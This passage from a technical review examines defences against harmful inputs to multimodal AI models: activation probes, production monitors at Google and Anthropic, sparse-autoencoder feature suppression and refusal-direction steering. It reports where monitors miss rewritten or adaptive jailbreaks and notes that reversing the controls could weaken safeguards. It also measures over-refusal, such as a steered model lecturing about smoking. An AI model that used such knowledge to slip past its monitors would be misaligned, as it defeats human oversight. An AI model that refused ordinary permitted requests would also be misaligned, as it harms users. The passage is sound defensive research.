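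Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the direction causally affects the model's decisions. They subtracted $\alpha\hat{w}$, a multiple of the unit-length probe direction, from the activations of unsafe prompts and gave the result back to the same probe. Nearly all the labels changed to "safe", whereas subtracting a random direction had little effect. But for a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the subtraction changes the score of an activation $x$ to

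$$w\cdot(x-\alpha\hat{w})+b = w\cdot x+b-\alpha\|w\|$$

which must become negative once $\alpha$ is large enough. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to $w$, so it hardly changes the score. The test would give this result even if the language model never used the direction.

### Probes on multimodal models

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, look for a layer where an input has similar activations whatever its language or modality. With $a_i$ as the activations for an image and $b_i$ as those for its caption, they choose the layer with the highest value of

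$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(a_i,b_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(a_i,b_j)$$

The first term measures the similarity of matching pairs, and the second subtracts the similarity of mismatched pairs, so a high cosine similarity between all activations doesn't raise the score. In the multimodal model Molmo-7B, $U$ was highest at layer 22 of 28. Verma and colleagues averaged that layer's activations over all tokens and trained a small network with two hidden layers on the result to detect harm, which makes OMNIGUARD a nonlinear probe.

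On six benchmarks of images with questions, OMNIGUARD detected an average of 95.4% of harmful inputs. It detected 92% on VLSBench, where the questions look harmless without the images, so reading the language model's activations may help detect harm that arises only when image and question are combined. For harmful speech, detection ranged from 82% to 99% across nine tests. On a set of text prompts, OMNIGUARD took 0.04 seconds, about 1/120 of the time taken by the fastest guard model.

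Verma and colleagues give no false-positive rates, but their text results suggest that these may be high. One of the comparison classifiers flagged almost nothing. Its accuracy was close to zero on nine test sets, so nearly all the prompts in those sets must be harmful. Its accuracy was 39% to 50% on the other four, so those must include many harmless prompts. OMNIGUARD's accuracy was 87% to 95% on the nine harmful sets but only 69% to 77% on the four mixed sets. If it caught 90% of the harmful prompts in an evenly mixed set and was 75% accurate overall, it would have flagged 40% of the harmless ones. The guard model PolyGuard was slightly more accurate than OMNIGUARD on all four mixed sets.

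The image classifier may also have learned to tell its source datasets apart, because all 517 harmless training examples came from one general benchmark and the 3,024 harmful ones came from two others.

#### Detecting an impulse to refuse

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measure how strongly a model's activations point towards words of refusal. They use the model's own output matrix $W$ to turn the last token's activation at layer $l$, $h_l$, into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then compare these scores with a vector $r$ that is 1 for about twenty words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately", and 0 for all others:

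$$F_l = \cos(Wh_l,\, r)$$

The monitor sums $F_l$ over the layers that respond most strongly to harm. Jiang and colleagues found these layers using six unsafe and six safe examples. The method doesn't require training a classifier. The table gives the AUROC for three multimodal models.

| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
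| CogVLM | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

HiddenDetect's average score for LLaVA was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the best other method. However, the harmless images in both image tests came from MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary visual questions, so part of the near-perfect score on MM-SafetyBench may reflect differences between the benchmarks. Scores were lower on XSTest, a harder test because its safe prompts resemble unsafe ones.

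The choice of layers matters more for images than for text. The refusal signal peaked in later layers when a harmful request included a generated image, and the model was more likely to comply when the peak came late. On FigImg, using every layer instead of the selected ones lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.64.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li et al., 2026) reports effective detection with simple statistics on internal vectors. *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan et al., 2026) trains a detector on selected neurons and reports that it also works on harmless datasets and types of attack that were not in its training data, which is a more informative test than another high score on familiar data.

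### Probes in production

Anthropic and Google each published evidence from real traffic or deployment in January 2026. They tested mainly on text, but their systems are a good guide to what a multimodal monitor would need.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work that informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. Because attacks are rare, they chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The table shows how input length affects four monitors.

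| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Nonlinear probe selected by the team | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails because it averages over the whole input, so a harmful passage of 100 tokens in an input of 900,000 has only about 0.01% of the weight. Taking the highest running average solves this, but a long input has many more places where the score can be high by chance. The selected probe limits both errors by averaging over short windows with learned weights and then taking the highest result.

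Running the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models it was compared with. Passing the most uncertain 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

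Anthropic's system uses a linear probe as the first of two checks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train the probe on activations from every layer. Each training conversation has only one label, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. They therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give more weight in training to the points where its scores for harm are highest. This lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless.

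If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines the two. The probe's and classifier's errors were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the classifier can remove many of the probe's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate would be about a twentieth of the 1% in the worked example. The system also needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that checks every exchange.

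These figures don't show how many harmful requests the system missed. The best evidence on that comes from 198,000 attempts by paid testers. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that could get detailed answers to all eight target questions.

### How thresholds drift

Even if the monitor and the model stay the same, a threshold can stop working because of the modality gap between images and text or, as the Gemini probes show, because of changes in input length.

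A monitor's results also depend on the source of the data. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats, but they flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Guard models' scores vary between datasets too. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports that Llama Guard 3 scored 49 out of 100 on ToxicChat and 99 on HarmBench, where almost all the prompts are harmful.

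An operator can correct for a simple shift by setting a separate threshold for each modality and source. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold should be the score that 99.9% of recent harmless inputs stay below. This requires no harmful examples, but it takes many thousands of harmless ones, because only about one in a thousand scores above the threshold.

Recalibrating a detector's threshold can't help when the ranking of harmful and harmless inputs changes. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an existing detector on LLaVA with five types of attack. The detector's AUROC was 1.00 on one type and 0.06 on another. Harmful inputs of the second type nearly always scored lower than harmless ones, so no single threshold could work for both types.

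### What a monitor can do that erasure can't

A monitor leaves the model's vectors unchanged, so the model can still recognise harm. By contrast, LLaVA with a retrained encoder described a sink of blood as water. Inputs that don't trigger an alarm get the same outputs as before, so image quality and general accuracy don't fall.

Operators can also respond to a monitor's score differently in different settings. A children's app might block a picture that a hospital's system should accept, and a service could send uncertain cases to a person. An operator can combine scores over time to notice an account that repeatedly sends borderline requests. Erasure, by contrast, applies the same change to everyone and leaves no record of what people tried to do.

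Updating a monitor is also quick. OMNIGUARD was barely better than guessing at detecting harmful requests hidden in computer code, but became almost perfectly accurate after training on fewer than five examples. The main model did not need retraining.

Users of open-weight models can run them without a monitor. A monitor can also miss tampered inputs, and adversaries who know its threshold may evade it, as they did with HyPE. If a monitor reads a model's activations, it depends on that model's geometry, so developers have to retest it, and often retrain it, whenever they update the model.

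## Turning individual features down

A monitor only reads a feature. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, also lets a defender change one. The defender encodes a vector $v$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, sets one entry $z_j$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes the list, and passes the result to the next layer. If $\hat{v}$ is the ordinary reconstruction and $D_j$ is the feature's direction, the next layer receives

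$$v' = \hat{v} + (\alpha - z_j)\,D_j$$

The reconstruction always omits part of $v$, so the next layer doesn't receive it. A defender can avoid this by making the same change to the original vector, which gives $v + (\alpha - z_j)D_j$.

In the worked example, with the best dictionary, the embedding of the street with a fight is 0.8 times the street feature plus 0.6 times the fight feature. Setting the fight feature to zero leaves $(0.64, 0.48, 0)$, which rescales to $(0.80, 0.60, 0)$, the embedding of the plain street. The plain street doesn't move, because its fight feature is already zero, whereas projection moved both captions. But the result depends on the dictionary. If it had one feature for each of the four captions, turning off the feature for the street with a fight would delete the street as well.

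### How many of CLIP's features can be steered

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues measured this in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They gave each layer of a small CLIP image encoder a dictionary of 49,152 features. To test a feature, they set it to a very high value at every position in the image and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. With $P_i(w)$ as the probability of word $w$ for image $i$ before the change and $\tilde{P}_i(w)$ as the probability after it, the feature's steerability is in effect

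$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{w}\left(\tilde{P}_i(w)-P_i(w)\right)^2$$

A feature scores about 1 if it moves nearly all the probability onto one word, and about $1/n$ if it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words. The team counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, or roughly ten words or fewer. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tried passed, including about 100 that moved all the probability to a single word. In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features usually passed.

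The share was similar for the original neurons (the coordinates of the activation vector), but there are only 768 of them. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50.

The measure has two limitations for a defender. It ignores meaning, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can still score well. It also measures the effect of turning a feature up, which doesn't show that turning it down would remove the concept.

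Joseph and colleagues tested suppression separately. CLIP can mistake a photographed object for a tiger if someone has written "tiger" on the picture. The team identified features that were more active on images with added words, included others with similar directions, and turned off all 495 in the last layer, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy on three sets of such pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. An existing defence that adds a learned token to the text prompt did about as well, and combining the two methods raised accuracy on the third set to 88%.

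Middle layers worked best in a different test on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour interferes with CLIP's judgement of gender. Turning off features for blond hair raised accuracy on the worst group from 77.8% to 81.1%. The published scores move in steps of 1/180, so the gain is probably six more correct answers out of 180. In a test with birds and misleading backgrounds, an early layer worked best, and accuracy on the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%.

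### Editing what a multimodal model receives

A change in the image encoder can also affect what an attached language model writes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted an autoencoder between CLIP's image encoder and the rest of LLaVA. They showed LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a short love poem, and increased the value of a feature for pencils. As the value rose, the poem took on attributes of pencils and finally was only about pencils.

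They also set features to negative values. Given a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the board and the strawberries. The team suggest this method could filter harmful content before it reaches the language model. The method would also make some of LLaVA's descriptions false, as retraining the encoder did.

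*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives individual examples of suppressing features, but its measured results come from raising them. In that test, LLaVA describes an image in one word while a feature is raised, and the paper reports the similarity between that word and the images that most activate the feature. With a white image, the similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259, about two thirds of the way to 0.283, the typical similarity between a picture and its correct name.

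When Kulkarni and colleagues tested LLaVA in a similar way, only 19% of the features were above average in both interpretability and steerability, and 36% were below average in both. To address this, they delete the least useful features and train a small additional dictionary for concepts that the user names, which raised average steerability by 14.5%. A defender could presumably use this method to add a missing feature for weapons, but would still have to define "weapon", which is harder.

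#### Sparsity without a decoder

Qin and colleagues trained Sparse CLIP to produce sparse embeddings from the start, so it needs no reconstruction. They connected its image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B and edited the features before passing them to the language model. The combined model answered visual questions about as well as one with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Since most of the features respond to both images and text, a user can find the right ones by typing a word. In one example, the team turned off the features for "password", and the model no longer mentioned the password in a picture.

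They then tested steering on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each one, they turned off the features most closely linked to the correct label and raised those linked to another label chosen at random. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Raising several features strongly often corrupted the answers, so the team settled on one or two features at moderate strength. Because they made both changes at once, the test doesn't show how well turning features down works by itself.

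### Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control

*DACO* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) applies feature control directly to harmful requests. Its method, Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control, changes the activations of the language model, where image and text are already combined. It can therefore act on harm that neither the image nor the text contains alone.

The work begins with 15,661 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. For each noun, the team use CLIP to search a collection of about three million captioned images for examples. They rank each image–caption pair by

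$$\sqrt{-\ln s_{\text{image}}-\ln s_{\text{text}}}$$

where the two values of $s$ are the similarities of the image and the caption to the noun, and a lower result is better. The ranking depends on the product of the similarities, so both have to be high. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but a product of only 0.09 instead of 0.25.

The team use the 50 best pairs as positive examples and 50 random pairs from the worst quarter as negative ones. They run the multimodal model on both sets and take the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last input token, separately in each of layers 15 to 19. They repeat this calculation, known as the difference of class means, for thousands of concepts. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then rates every concept as desirable or undesirable.

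Luo and colleagues use these vectors as the starting directions of a sparse autoencoder, which they train on the model's activations. Training changes the directions, so each feature needs a new label. They average the vectors of the most undesirable concepts and label a feature undesirable if its cosine distance from this average is at most 0.11. They find desirable features in the same way.

During the first 50 tokens of an answer, DACO encodes each activation $h$ and changes it to

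$$h' = h + \sum_j \hat{c}_j D_j, \qquad \hat{c}_j = \begin{cases}-z_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ is undesirable}\\ 0.7 & \text{if it is desirable}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This removes each undesirable feature by exactly the amount it is active. The change applies to the original activation, so reconstruction error does not directly degrade it.

Two details make DACO less selective than its large dictionary suggests. If cosine distance has its usual meaning, a limit of 0.11 requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.89, so every undesirable feature lies within about 27 degrees of one average direction. DACO would leave a harm untouched if the model represented it elsewhere. The method also adds the desirable features to every activation, whatever the request. As the team increased the strength of this addition, responses became safer but accuracy on visual questions fell. The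 team reports strengths from 0.3 to 0.9 but not zero, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from turning harmful features down.

#### Safety and utility results

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two safety columns show average scores from the classifier Qwen3Guard, with a safe response scored as 1, a controversial one as 0.5 and an unsafe one as 0. MMMU is a set of multiple-choice visual questions in 30 subjects. The over-refusal rate is measured on harmless requests with something alarming in the picture or wording.

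| Method | Safety, JailBreakV | Safety, MM-SafetyBench | MMMU accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.65 | 54.6% | 9% |
| Safety prompt | 0.62 | 0.71 | 51.6% | 22% |
| Fixed amounts of 20 concept vectors | 0.68 | 0.74 | 44.1% | 18% |
| Original dictionary, no autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.84 | 49.6% | 12% |
| DACO | 0.84 | 0.98 | 52.1% | 11% |

DACO was the safest method and lost the least accuracy of the three that edit activations. The method in the third row uses vectors from the same dictionary but adds or subtracts the same amount every time, so DACO's better results suggest that matching the edit to the input matters. The method in the fourth row finds the best combination of concept vectors for each activation and subtracts the undesirable ones. It added 49% to the time per token, compared with 15% for DACO.

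DACO had similar results on two other models. On JailBreakV, it raised the safety score from 0.20 to 0.80 for LLaVA 1.6 and from 0.65 to 0.97 for InternVL3.5. Their MMMU accuracy fell by 1.5 and 4.3 points, respectively.

The supplement to the conference version, *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, breaks the scores down by type of harm. For Qwen2.5-VL on JailBreakV, the score improved from 0.47 to 0.92 for privacy violations, but only from 0.62 to 0.81 for violence. The model's score on open-ended visual questions fell from 68.1 to 65.0.

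One worry is that related Qwen models rated the concepts, answered the requests and judged the answers. In the supplement, using an InternVL model as the rater and an unrelated classifier as the judge lowered the score only from 0.903 to 0.891. Building the dictionary from captions without images lowered it to 0.848, so the images did contribute.

Counting refusals also misses some side effects. For example, the steered model lectured the user about smoking before writing a brochure for a family beach, because cigarettes were visible in the picture. Both safety benchmarks are fixed collections of requests, so the scores don't show how DACO would perform against someone who had adapted to it. *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* acknowledges that reversing the controls could weaken a model's safeguards.

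*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses a similar dictionary more selectively. Its control for robots weakens only the riskiest concepts, and only when a total harm score passes a threshold. *Dr. No* (2026) uses sparse features from a similar dictionary to make a multimodal model decline questions that it can't answer from the image.

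### Concept Steerers for image generation

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, apply a sparse autoencoder to the tenth of the twelve layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They encode a short list of words for the unwanted concept, such as "naked" and "nude", multiply the resulting features $z_C$ by a negative number $\lambda$, and add the decoded result to the prompt's vectors $x$:

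$$x' = x + D(\lambda z_C)$$

The method takes its features from the concept's words, not from the user's prompt, so for a given concept and strength it subtracts the same vectors from every prompt, including harmless ones. It uses up to 32 features per token, which makes it closer to subtracting a cleaned-up concept embedding than to turning down one feature.

On I2P prompts, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. On four collections of adversarial prompts, it fell from an average of 87% to 4.3%. FID worsened from 16.7 to 18.7, and each image took 0.14 seconds longer. People who compared 50 safe images from the original model with steered versions had almost no overall preference. But Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on I2P prompts and reported results for several layers and strengths on the same set, so the I2P result probably overstates the method's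 effect. The adversarial prompts are a better test, but they too came from existing collections.

### Finding the right feature and changing it safely

A feature's label can be a poor guide to what it represents. When Luo and colleagues examined a request for help with a timeshare scam, the most active features had labels such as "franchise", "quotation" and "criminal record". A request for a threatening ransom email activated features labelled "questionnaire" and "shooting script". "Aggressiveness" appeared in all three of their published examples, so it may respond to the hostile style of such prompts more than to any particular harm.

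Images add another problem, because an image encoder mixes information from different parts of a picture. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the place where a CLIP feature is most active often differs from the place that causes the activity. One feature seemed to represent an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose to activate. A defender who labelled features by the patches where they were most active could turn down the wrong one.

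Turning down a single feature may have little effect, even if it is the right one. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing features directly never changed an aircraft classifier's final answer, although the image regions linked to those features often mattered to it. Suppressing written words in CLIP took hundreds of features, and violence takes far more varied forms. Turning down more features removes more harmful content, but also more harmless content.

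Reconstructing a vector with an autoencoder loses some information, even if no feature is turned down. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, an autoencoder trained on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder explained about 67% of the variance with 20 active features per vector. Qin and colleagues found that passing CLIP's vectors through another published autoencoder, with no feature changed, lowered classification accuracy by one to two points.

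Adding the edit to the original vector avoids that loss, but a strong edit can still produce vectors unlike any the model normally handles. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested four such controls inside image generators. Visible defects appeared in 43% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% or 2% without the controls. Two of the four controls added their edits to the original activations, so reconstruction error can't be the whole explanation. The paper also cites text-only research in which changing features linked to refusal improved safety but damaged unrelated abilities, whichever features the researchers chose.

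Their alternative uses the autoencoder only to find the patches that contain an unwanted object, and replaces those patches with others from the same image. This reduced defects to between 8% and 23%, except in images of people, where the rate stayed at 31%. For nudity, steering worked about as well as replacement. Steering cut the number of exposed body parts detected from 743 to 18, and replacement cut it to 21. Cassano and colleagues conclude that a feature can be good for detecting something without being good for controlling it.

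Few of these studies test harmful content. The work on CLIP's image encoder used hair colour, backgrounds, written words and household objects. DACO and Concept Steerers used harmful requests, but DACO edits a language model's activations and Concept Steerers edits a middle layer of a text encoder, so neither changes a finished joint embedding. Success with objects such as pencils is weak evidence that the method would work on violence, especially since features for rare concepts often fail to reappear when researchers train the autoencoder again.

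## Steering a multimodal model towards refusal

DACO adjusts many features at once. A simpler intervention uses a single vector, the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations when it refuses and when it complies. Most multimodal models contain a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, but it refuses much less reliably when an image accompanies the request.

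### Why adding an image weakens refusals

The clearest measurements are in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* by Liu, Shang and colleagues, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2025. They tested three multimodal models on 1,110 requests, each paired with a harmless picture. The requests state the harm in words and make sense without an image. The table shows the share of answers that another language model judged unsafe.

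| Input | LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA 1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and a written caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and the original image | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Original image, after correction | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

A caption made little difference, but a blank image weakened refusals about as much as the real one, so the image's content can't be the main cause. Liu and colleagues propose that any image shifts the activations away from those on which the language model learned to refuse. In a two-dimensional plot, activations for inputs with an image are separate from those for text alone. This separation is weak evidence by itself, because it may not affect refusals. The correction in the last row is better evidence, because it changes the activations and measures the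 effect.

Let $h_o$ be the activation for a request with its image, $h_t$ for the request alone, and $h_c$ for the request with a meaningless image. The corrected activation is

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Suppose that any image adds a fixed shift $g$ and that this image's content adds $v$. Then $h_o = h_t + g + v$ and $h_c = h_t + g$. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is $h^* = h_t + v$, which keeps the content of the image and removes the shift. (A later equation in the paper subtracts the difference instead, which contradicts the derivation.)

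The results in the table come from calculating $h_t - h_c$ separately for every request, which means running the model on two extra inputs each time. Using a single vector for the whole dataset takes less compute, and it lowered the 7B model's rate to 5.4%. The team took this vector from a principal component analysis of the differences. That analysis usually subtracts the average first, which would remove the shift that all requests share, so it isn't clear exactly how they calculated the vector.

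The single-vector correction worked best when applied to all 32 layers. In one comparison, correcting every layer left 4.3% of the 7B model's answers unsafe, while correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9%. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 sometimes improved safety further but often made answers less useful. With the separate vectors, the 7B model scored about two points lower on each of two tests of general ability.

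The correction can restore only refusals that the text alone would have triggered. If the harm is only in the image, the correction has no refusal to restore.

### How MARS applies a text direction to images

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, June 2026) deals with images that are themselves harmful. Its method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), needs no harmful images and no training.

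MARS first computes a refusal direction from text prompts. It gives the model 100 malicious instructions and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca, and keeps the malicious ones that the model refuses and the ordinary ones that the model answers. It records the activation at the last input token, just before the answer begins. The refusal direction $d$ is $\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{acc}}$, rescaled to length one, where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ are the average activations for refused and accepted prompts.

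They first tried the simplest way of strengthening refusal:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this doubles the part of the activation that lies along $d$. Three models were then prompted to describe safe and unsafe images from ViSU. In most layers, steering led to more refusals of unsafe images than of safe ones, so a direction derived from text contains information about harm in images. But the results depended heavily on the layer. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, the steered model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

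#### Re-centring with coloured images

Multiplying an image's score along $d$ pushes both safe and unsafe images towards refusal, because an offset like the modality gap between encoders gives both high scores.

Safe images scored high along $d$, but Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of them before steering. A score that goes with refusal in text therefore doesn't have the same effect when an image produces it, possibly because images also shift the activation in other directions that later layers use. So the high scores need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that images make models refuse less.

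To measure the offset, D'Incà and colleagues run the model on randomly coloured images, which have no meaning, and average the activations. They then subtract this average, $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, from an input's activation to get $h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}$. As with the modality gap, this re-centring is equivalent to moving the threshold, in this case from zero to the score of a meaningless image. It cut the model Molmo2's refusal rate from 99.2% to 7.3% on safe images, and from 97.1% to 68.1% on unsafe ones. The team used 128 coloured images, but eight gave similar results.

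#### One-sided steering and its strength

MARS steers only inputs with a positive score. It calculates

$$s = \max(0,\ h_c \cdot d)\,d$$

which is zero for any input on the accepting side. Next it finds the distance from the input to the nearer of the two text averages (which the team also re-centre), and uses that distance to set the strength:

$$r = \min\left(\|h_c-\mu_{\text{acc}}\|,\ \|h_c-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|\right), \qquad h' = h + \frac{r}{\|s\|+\epsilon}\,s$$

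The tiny number $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. D'Incà and colleagues limit the step to $r$ because a longer one could produce activations unlike any in their text data.

The size of the score has almost no effect on the strength of the push. When the score is positive, $s/\|s\|$ equals $d$, so the push is almost exactly $r\,d$. MARS is in effect a yes-or-no classifier followed by a full-strength push. A harmless image just above the threshold, with a score of 0.1, gets the same push as an obviously violent one with a score of 5 if they are equally far from the nearest average.

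#### Choosing the layer

MARS scores every layer on three measures and picks the layer with the highest total. All three use only text and the average for coloured images. The first is the cosine similarity between $d$ and a second refusal direction computed from other prompts. The second is how accurately the nearest average classifies those prompts as safe or unsafe. The third is the average distance along $d$ between safe prompts and the midpoint of the two text averages. Both directions use harmless prompts from Alpaca, so their similarity may partly reflect that shared source, as with the harm probes discussed earlier.

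For Gemma 3, the procedure selected layer 26, far from the problematic layer 10. With every layer steered instead, Gemma 3 refused only 0.8% of unsafe images, and its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU test, fell from 26.5% to 17.4%.

At the chosen layer, MARS changes all input positions and the first generated token, which largely determines whether the model refuses. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which trains a model to refuse according to configurable rules, warns that steering the later text positions can crowd out information from the image. To counter this, it trains the steering to match a shift measured from images alone, a safeguard that MARS lacks.

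### What MARS gained and lost

The table gives refusal rates before and after MARS, along with accuracy on MMMU. The video test pairs harmful videos with requests that sound harmless.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Harmful video requests refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | not tested | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
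| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

The best result is Qwen3-VL's gain of 59.4 points on video, using a direction computed without any harmful images or videos. InternVL 3.5 gained only 7.2 points on the same test. SASA, a competing method that trains a classifier on multimodal safety data, did better than MARS on video in three of the four models; the exception was Qwen3-VL, where SASA reached 40.3%. But SASA also made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of safe images.

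D'Incà and colleagues give no refusal rates for harmless videos. MARS corrects for the offset of still images. If videos have a larger offset, some of the gain on video could come from the model refusing videos in general, whether or not they are harmful.

Qwen3.5 lost the most accuracy, about a quarter on MMMU and nearly a third on MMMU-Pro, where it fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. The paper describes this as modest over-refusal, but Qwen3.5 had the lowest refusal rate on safe images, so the safe-image test did not reveal the loss. AdaSteer, another steering method that uses only text data, raised the same model's MMMU accuracy slightly, to 52.0%.

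The 78.5% of ViSU's unsafe images that Qwen3-VL refused to describe probably includes some harmless ones, since people had judged about a quarter of the images labelled unsafe to be harmless. Refusing to describe a picture also isn't always right, because a blind user may need to know that a photograph shows an injury.

Finally, the team count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On HADES, a set of harmful images with text in them, InternVL 3.5 refused 88.3% of requests by this measure, but a safety classifier judged only 79.8% of its answers safe. At least 8.5% of its answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe. Conversely, Gemma 3 refused 59.2% of the HADES requests, but the classifier judged 82.1% of its answers safe.

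MARS can work only if the language model already has some tendency to refuse. LLaVA 1.5 refused 33 of the 100 malicious instructions, and a direction computed from those 33 still raised its refusals by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on unsafe ViSU images. A more basic worry is that one direction may not cover every reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues this for text-only models, using separate directions for different sets of requests a model should decline. The malicious instructions used to compute MARS's direction all come from one collection.

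### A push fitted to each query

Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, instead attribute missed harm to the model paying too little attention to the dangerous part of the picture. They showed LLaVA 1.5 images of either everyday objects or weapons and asked how to make the item shown. The activations for the two groups were hard to separate. Adding an instruction to refuse unsafe requests didn't help, but a one-sentence description of the image did, and using both helped most.

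Their method, multimodal risk-adaptive steering, uses this to estimate the risk of each query. The model first writes a one-sentence description of the image. It then receives the query again with this description and a safety instruction, and generates three tokens. The method compares the model's word probabilities at these three steps with those of a typical refusal, giving the three steps weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The result is a similarity $S$, which the method turns into a risk between 0 and 1:

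$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(S-S_b)}}$$

For the 7B version of LLaVA 1.5, $S_b$ is 0.712 and $a$ is about 16. A similarity of 0.6 gives a risk of 0.14, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.80.

The model then answers the original query, without the description or the safety instruction. For the first three tokens of the answer, the method changes the last layer's activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \rho\,(\mu_{\text{ref}} - h) = (1-\rho)\,h + \rho\,\mu_{\text{ref}}$$

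where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average activation at the same position over 50 harmful text requests. The direction of the push therefore depends on where the query starts. When $\rho$ is near 1, the formula almost replaces the activation with that average. In the last layer, which directly determines the next word, this comes close to dictating the opening of a refusal.

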